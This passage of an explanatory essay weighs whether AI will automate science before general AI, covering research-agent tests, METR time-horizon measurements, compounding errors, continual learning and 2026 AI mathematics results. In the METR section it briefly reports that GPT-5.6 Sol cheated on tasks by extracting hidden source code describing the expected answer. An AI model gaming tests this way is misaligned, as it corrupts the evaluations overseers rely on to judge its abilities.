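The comparison is hard on the models because a published method is a success selected from many attempts, and most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail too. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might have found nothing as good. The test therefore shows that the models can't reliably match a good published result, which is a higher standard than an ordinary researcher meets in a given month.

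### Questions without a score

InnovationEval still gave agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips, and six days. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

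One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the experts. Their first hypotheses were also similar to those the human researchers had started with.

Both agents went wrong in interpreting their early results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped its hypotheses one by one after weak experiments, then concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first and gave up on ideas too easily, so it ended up with its least interesting one. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

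The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and this part of the experiment was more encouraging for automation. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. If AI can judge research better than it can do research, developers could use AI reviewers to train AI researchers. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

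Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to compare it with. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the results, two of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. However, they recruited collaborators with other views, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the engineering went better than that. The median forecaster had given the papers a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

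Opus 4.8 took both tests, so newer models can't explain the whole difference between these rejections and the success on TasteVal. On TasteVal it had a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best human attempts. On the open questions it produced two papers that the experts thought had little to offer.

A more likely explanation is that TasteVal gives the model a score after every experiment, so the model only has to find out what raises it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when they had given an idea a fair test. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something in between by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. One would expect these drops if the score helps, but with only four tasks they could be chance, and the human experts whose results set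 the standard had been able to see their scores.

In InnovationEval, Sol and Fable 5 failed to match the human result even with a score to guide them, apparently because existing methods weren't enough to reach it. So AI seems to have good research judgement when the goal is measurable and existing methods can achieve most of it.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the AI research at leading companies is open-ended and how much is improving a well-defined number. If it is mostly the latter, as Clark suggests in his remarks about perspiration, AI could do most AI research fairly soon, though it would still need people for the rest.

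### Choosing the problem

People chose the problem in every test that ran experiments, but a few researchers have begun to let AI choose it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked its own questions and turned them into five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. One or two sentences setting the research area were enough to change the kind of work the agent produced. The paper says that the ability to formulate important questions now needs the most work, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents do very little high-level planning.

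No test yet measures how well models judge research problems whose value becomes clear only after years. Asking today's models which lines of work to fund, given the scientific literature of 1990, wouldn't be a fair test because their training data includes what happened next. A fair test would need a model trained only on texts from before the outcomes were known, like the one Hassabis has proposed for rediscovering relativity. Mathematics has the same problem, because checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

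Forecasts already depend on this unmeasured skill. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. To do this, they had to assume that AI is improving as fast at choosing problems as it is at choosing experiments.

Philosophers have long asked whether there could be a method for deciding what is worth pursuing. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated it in 1879 as a problem of economics, in which researchers should put their effort where it buys the most knowledge for its cost. A simple modern version is

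expected value = chance of success × value of success − cost

Suppose a safe project has a 50% chance of a result worth 10, and a bold one has a 2% chance of a result worth 1,000. If they cost the same, the bold project is better, with an expected value of 20 against 5. But if its real chance is 0.2%, its expected value drops to 2 and the safe project is better. A machine can do this calculation instantly, but to learn from experience whether the chance is 2% or 0.2%, it would need to see hundreds of similar projects, and a really new idea doesn't have that many precedents.

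Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that it can be reasonable to pursue a theory without yet accepting it, if it has been solving problems faster than its rivals. A machine could estimate that rate from published papers, and a judge trained on citations does something similar. Such estimates work for a line of research with a track record, but they give little guidance about the first step of a new one.

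Thomas Kuhn doubted that any formula could settle the choice between rival theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), he argued that scientists share standards such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but reasonably weigh them differently. Kuhn was writing about explicit rules, so his argument doesn't prove that machines can't have taste. A neural network can learn to weigh standards from examples without anyone writing the rules down.

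He also thought the disagreement was useful, because it lets a scientific community spread its risk while a new theory is too young to judge. This point may matter more for automation. Such disagreement is common. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If copies of one model chose all the problems, a field could lose much of that variety even if the model's taste was as good as any single scientist's.

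Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that the significance of a scientific question depends partly on what people need and care about, not only on facts about nature. If he is right, an AI would have to understand human lives about as well as a good doctor does to choose medical problems well, and medical science would be closer to requiring general human-level AI than its laboratory work suggests. An AI looking for cheaper ways to train language models would need much less of that understanding.

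## Long tasks and learning on the job

A researcher with excellent taste can still fail by losing track of a project halfway through. Most of the tests of research judgement lasted less than a week, while real projects often take months or years, and researchers learn a great deal along the way. Automated science may therefore have to wait for AI that can keep track of a project for months and learn as it works. Whether this would also delay human-level AI depends on how many other jobs need the same abilities.

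### How METR measures long tasks

The usual measure of how long a task AI can handle is METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR introduced it in 2025 and calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do each task, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
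2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at any task length. The lengths are on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight to 16.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

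The curve has the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(task length / horizon)))

where b sets how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. Here is an example with invented results for a model that attempts 20 tasks of each length:

| Time the task takes a person | Successes | Fitted curve (b = 0.7, horizon = 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 of 20 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 16 of 20 | 80% |
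| 4 hours | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. The horizon measures how much human work the model can replace, not how long the model runs, so it might finish a task that takes a human four hours in ten minutes.

A few long tasks can change the result a lot. If the model had failed all the 16-hour tasks, the best-fitting curve would cross 50% at just under three hours, even though the model solved half of the four-hour tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four, and so got a horizon of only 59 minutes. The essay objects that people were drawing large conclusions about AI from just 14 tasks.

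### The trend up to November 2026

Horizons have still grown quickly. The table gives METR's estimates, except for the last row, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to The Information.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | About 110 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
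| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week | |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for recent models. Cotra expected fast progress but still underestimated it, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and her forecast already felt much too conservative to her.

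Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes

log₂(167 / 40) ≈ 2.1 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 and year-long tasks (2,000 hours) in mid-2028. At the older rate of seven months, those dates would be early 2028 and early 2030.

It isn't clear what a one-year horizon would mean, though. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, pointed out in a January post for METR (2026) that every task in the suite is self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR's data can't distinguish these cases because none of its tasks involved interacting with a person.

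Kwa also mentions an argument that the trend must eventually accelerate, since a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon. But there is very little data on how sharply it would accelerate. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing that assumption alone can put the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues test public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

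Long tasks are expensive to make, and paying people to do them costs even more. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the time for the rest. By August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

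The third difficulty is that some important work has no automatic score. In one of the new tests, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar was lower than being useful, but they suggest progress. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

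### Objections to the time horizon

Most of the tasks are software tasks, and Kwa agrees that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other areas, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. These differences limit how far the headline figure applies to AI in general, but they support the view that science will be automated first, because AI's horizon is long in two of the skills that mathematics and AI research require most and very short in a physical skill that neither requires.

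The tasks are also unusually tidy. Companies can train AI on anything a computer can score, so Kwa thinks it is hard to build a scored test that doesn't overestimate real performance. Naam tries to measure the overestimate. Naam calculates from benchmark scores that the best AI should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success by September 2026. The figure from OpenAI's own records was about 12 minutes and the figure from Google's was about 9 minutes, so the benchmark estimate was 133 and 177 times higher, respectively.

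Agents inside OpenAI often failed or needed help with tasks of a few hours, but did only somewhat worse when tasks were twice as long. Because their success rate changes so slowly with task length, it reaches 80% only on very short tasks. The 12-minute figure is therefore more likely to reflect problems that are common in tasks of any length, such as a vague instruction or a missing file, than agents losing track of what they're doing after 12 minutes.

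Other critics question the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate. But correcting this would push forecast dates back by about a year at most, because it would shorten every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

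Kwa's main reply is that the growth rate was always the important result. The horizons in the original study run from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in any one hardly changes the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. Allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The only possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

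However, the growth rate may not apply to other skills. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### How errors compound

A 50% horizon of a week also doesn't mean that AI can do a six-month project in weekly pieces. If each piece depends on the one before, the chances multiply. Suppose a project takes a person 1,000 hours, and divides into 25 pieces of 40 hours. An AI with a 40-hour horizon has an even chance at each piece, so its chance of getting all of them right is

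0.5²⁵ ≈ 1 in 34 million

Even if its success rate on each piece rose to 95%, the AI would finish the whole project correctly only 28% of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's results roughly fit a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under that model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could then do 13-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but only 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability. Kwa notes that METR can't measure 99% horizons directly, because this would take about 300 very different tasks at each length.

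People make mistakes too, of course. Long human projects survive because people notice the mistakes and go back. If the AI can check each piece and try again, the result of the calculation changes completely:

| What happens after each piece | Chance that all 25 are right |
|---|---|
| No check | 1 in 34 million |
| A perfect check, up to five attempts | 45% |
| A perfect check, up to ten attempts | 98% |
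| A check that passes 10% of faulty work, unlimited attempts | 9% |

With a perfect check and unlimited attempts, the project would take about 50 attempts in total, which is affordable if the AI is cheap. The last row shows that if the check misses one faulty piece in ten, the chance of success falls to 9%, however many attempts the AI makes.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If the AI fails because it has misunderstood the problem, it may fail the same way ten times. Earlier mistakes can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

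METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributed the growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete partly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. It also observed that agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string the steps together.

The three kinds of science differ in how easily work can be checked. In mathematics, a computer can check every line of a formal proof, so teams of agents can already work on one proof for days. In AI research, a program can check whether the code runs, but not whether an early result justifies dropping a hypothesis. Kirgis and colleagues' agents got that judgment wrong, and everything they did afterwards depended on it. In a laboratory, checking a result may mean repeating a three-week experiment. Agents should therefore become able to carry out months-long projects first in mathematics,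 and last in fields where mistakes take longest to show up.

### Learning on the job

Even an AI that made no mistakes might lack the knowledge that researchers gain from years of experience. A biologist who has spent ten years on one problem knows which published results to distrust, which methods are unreliable and which ideas the group has already tried. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. The model can use what it reads during a task, but it loses that information when the next task starts unless somebody has saved it. With continual learning, it would gain lasting skill from its work.

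Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made the best-known version of this argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, rather than because of their raw intelligence. He compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one, a method that wouldn't produce a good player however good the instructions became.

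METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some evidence of how much experience speeds up work. Contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. Most tasks in METR's test suite don't require that kind of familiarity, so the human times in the suite are closer to newcomers' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that took a newcomer a 40-hour week would take an experienced insider between two and eight hours. That could explain part of the difference between AI's test results and its performance inside companies, where it competes with insiders.

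The simplest of several possible substitutes for continual learning is for the AI to keep notes and read them before each session. Notes work well for facts, such as which settings made a training run crash, but less well for hunches that experts can't put into words, which is Patel's point about the saxophone.

A model with a long context can take a lot of text into account at once, so it has less need to choose what to write down. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. That is enough for the records of a small project, but not nearly enough for those of a career. Hendrycks and colleagues think long contexts hide models' weakness at storing new long-term memories, and they scored GPT-5 at zero for that ability.

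Memory may not be the main problem. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time, with notes they could save and search. Some runs made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misunderstood a delivery date and then spiralled into irrelevant complaints. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context filled up. The experiment shows that an AI can lose track of a long task even when it can look up its notes, though the models were from 2024 and early 2025 and newer ones may do much better.

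Retraining is more powerful because it changes the weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Drexler pointed out that each new model can learn from the work of thousands of copies of the last one. But models learn research taste only slowly from records of that work, and ten weeks is a long time to wait in the middle of a project.

A company can also divide a project among many agents, so that none of them has to remember all of it. This works best when the pieces fit together precisely, as the steps of a formal proof do. In most research, one result changes what the other pieces should be, so somebody has to keep the whole project in mind.

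Giving one group of agents these substitutes and another group real continual learning, then comparing them on the same problem for a year, would settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet. The substitutes currently look good enough for much of mathematics and some AI research. They look weakest for open-ended projects, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at those within days, so a lack of long-term learning probably wasn't why.

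### Does science need it more than other jobs?

If AI needs continual learning to do research, it also needs it for many other jobs. A family doctor gets to know patients over years, an electrician learns the quirks of old buildings, and a manager learns whom to trust. Both automated science and general human-level AI would then require continual learning, so this requirement can't by itself determine which comes first.

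A late date for learning can shrink the gap between them, though. Adding continual learning to both lists in the earlier example where research taste came early gives:

| Date for continual learning | Automated science | AI that can do every task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| 2033 | 2033 | 2035 | 2 years |
| 2040 | 2040 | 2040 | None |

So people who consider continual learning the last great obstacle should expect automated science and general human-level AI to arrive close together. They should still expect AI to automate research later than jobs made up of short, separate tasks, such as answering simple customer enquiries. This supports Erdil and Barnett's milder claim that AI will automate a lot of ordinary work before it fully automates research.

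The substitutes might work better in some fields than in others, and science has some advantages. Mathematicians and AI researchers write down an unusual amount of what they learn, in papers, code and logs of experiments, whereas much of what a good manager knows about a team is never written down, and an electrician's skill is partly manual. AI companies also control their own models' weights, so they can retrain a model on last month's research, which a hospital renting the same model usually can't do.

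On the other hand, a researcher has to learn things that nobody knew when the model was trained, whereas an electrician mostly applies existing knowledge to a new house. Even a recently trained model therefore starts each research project without some of the knowledge it will need. Notes may supply most of what is missing for a single project, but for a line of work that lasts ten years, they would have to contain everything that a human specialist gradually comes to understand.

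The strict definition of human-level AI that Sarma and colleagues describe includes learning new skills as well as the best professionals do, and Burnell and colleagues would test learning separately. An AI that relied on notes and frequent retraining could fail such a test, however good its research was. Automating science requires only the results, so if notes and retraining work well enough for research, science could be automated before AI meets those definitions.

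## Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best candidate for a science that AI could automate before it matches people at everything else, because it needs no laboratory and computers can check proofs. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, including one that a leading mathematician had thought might remain unsolved until 2050. But people still chose the problems, and choosing them may be the hardest part of mathematics to automate.

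### From competition problems to open ones

In 2024 AI was still working on problems people had already solved. That year a Google DeepMind system performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to the timeline on Lean's website. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

By May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

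The results in 2026 were much bigger than those of the year before. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In July, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a human colleague had suggested the problem.

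In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each, only one of which had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof with the help of several language models. Buckmaster credited the ideas behind their approach to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already shown that fluid equations can break down under less well-behaved forces.

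### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 papers produced by an internal model. Almost every result came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. People had posed the problems, often decades earlier, but nobody steered the model on most of them once it had started.

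One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions on his blog (Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*). She said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she called its central construction "alien". Lean had checked this proof, but not all of the 372.

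Another paper gave a way of multiplying two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, points out that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible, so the model didn't only confirm what mathematicians already suspected. It may help that with a yes-or-no question, an agent can try both to prove and to disprove a statement without a good hunch about which will work.

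### The Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes n measurements, such as samples of a sound, and calculates how much of each frequency they contain. Each of the n outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

output k = the sum over every j of (input j × e^(−2πi·jk/n))

Calculating the outputs one at a time takes about n² operations. In 1965 Cooley and Tukey published a much quicker method, the fast Fourier transform. It splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half separately, then combines the results with about n more operations. It splits the halves again in the same way, about log₂ n times in all, so the total is about n log n operations. Phones and MRI scanners use this method constantly, but nobody knew whether the factor of log n was necessary.

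OpenAI's October release included a method that needed slightly fewer operations. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new count as n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a million samples, that saves less than one operation in a trillion. The result mattered because n log n was no longer a limit.

On 24 November OpenAI found the limit for the standard theoretical model, the linear circuit, which Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains. A circuit starts with the n samples. Each gate takes two values that are already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results, and later gates can reuse the answer as often as they like. The cost is the number of gates. OpenAI proved that

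smallest possible number of gates ≈ n × √(log n)

apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. These are the counts for 1,048,576 samples, ignoring constant factors that could easily cancel the saving in practice:

| Method | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Each output separately | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform | 21 million |
| The new minimum | 4.7 million |

One half of the proof constructs circuits that need only about this many gates, and the other shows that no circuit can work with fewer. The second half has to rule out every smaller circuit, including designs nobody has thought of.

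The 41-page paper is from the same machine-generated collection as the October results, so the model probably worked with as little guidance. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI rebuilt and rechecked it.

On the same day, OpenAI proved another lower bound, which surprised Aaronson even more. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations, and many experts were confident that the minimum was close to n². OpenAI proved that it is about n^2.25. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any lower bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

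More than one company's models seem able to produce results like these. The day before, Anthropic and then OpenAI had each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs gave slightly different bounds.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only on one particular line, apart from some trivial cases. This puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

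Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student, and found the approach. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude towards the corresponding situation for the zeta function. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which had settled a related problem using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Near the end Claude was far ahead of Alpöge, who hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

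In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, with less guidance than Alpöge gave in November. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that Claude tried about 650 ideas that failed and used some 60 sub-agents, while the people involved offered little except encouragement. It didn't find a proof, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the 41.6% mathematicians had previously shown. The comparison with November can't show how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, because Claude may also have improved by then, and OpenAI had published useful new results.

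Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to trust the author or read the whole proof. People do have to make sure that the code proves the right theorem. One day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof on four grounds:

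1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

Such long arguments would be almost worthless without a checker. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 1,484,729 definitions and other declarations on which the main theorems depend. Suppose each had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed mistake. The chance that all of them were right would be

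0.999999^1,484,729 ≈ 23%

Humans also read proofs slowly. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Williams reports that mathematicians were still working through it after Lean had verified the 17 million lines.

Forecasters had not expected any of this so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

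### Checking what people had already proved

Two other projects used AI to translate known proofs into a form that a computer can check. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s.

On 26 October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

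This work required less originality than finding a new proof, because mathematicians had already supplied the main ideas. It's better evidence about AI's ability to handle long projects, because the AI had to keep thousands of pages of connected argument consistent.

People contributed different things to each of these results:

| Result | Who chose the problem | What people did | How it was checked |
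|---|---|---|---|
| October results | OpenAI, from problems mathematicians had posed | Gave a single prompt, in almost every case | Lean, for many of them |
| Fourier transform | OpenAI, from a long-standing question | Probably very little | Lean, then an outsider's recheck |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Found the approach and guided Claude for weeks | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | Had found the original proof in the 1990s | Computer-checked proof |
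| Finite simple groups | Axiom Math | Had written the original proof | Computer-checked proof |

### What AI hasn't taken over

Harvey, who studies algorithms for multiplication, thinks AI can now do mathematical research far better than any human, "at least the part that involves 'solving hard problems'". That leaves work such as asking new questions, building theories and deciding what matters, where a proof checker is little help.

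Choosing among existing problems may not be very hard to automate. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a program could identify it as important by counting them. Counting wouldn't work for a new question, which has no such record. The model wrote the proofs, but people still chose which problems it worked on. Alpöge praised OpenAI's staff for their good taste in choosing certain problems, and said that their results had helped him see which problems could be solved next.

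Theory-building is harder to assess. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If so, Claude has already done some theory-building. But a theory is valuable because other people can use it elsewhere, and nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians have already worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". So some of AI's ideas seem to be reusable.

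AI may also do much of the explaining. Harvey relied on long discussions with Claude Fable 5.1 to understand the multiplication method, and Moshkovitz got clear claims from OpenAI's Astra that she couldn't find in the paper. Five days after the Riemann proof appeared, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Work on a guide for human readers is going more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, also written with AI, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements but doesn't yet prove them.

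Whether this last gap matters depends on the purpose of mathematics. If the purpose is for people to understand it, AI's work isn't finished until they do. If the purpose is to find true statements and use them, AI might be able to build on its own proofs without anyone understanding them. Aaronson wants human understanding to remain central, but he recognises that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

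### Early-career mathematicians

Harvey describes pain and a "profound sense of loss" among mathematicians after OpenAI's October release. Their careers could suffer long before AI can do all of mathematics. Young mathematicians usually prove their ability by solving problems that others have posed. If AI does that better, they lose the normal way into the profession, even if universities still need experienced people to choose the questions. Harvey doubts that anyone will take humans seriously as authors of research papers for much longer.

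### Sciences without proof checkers

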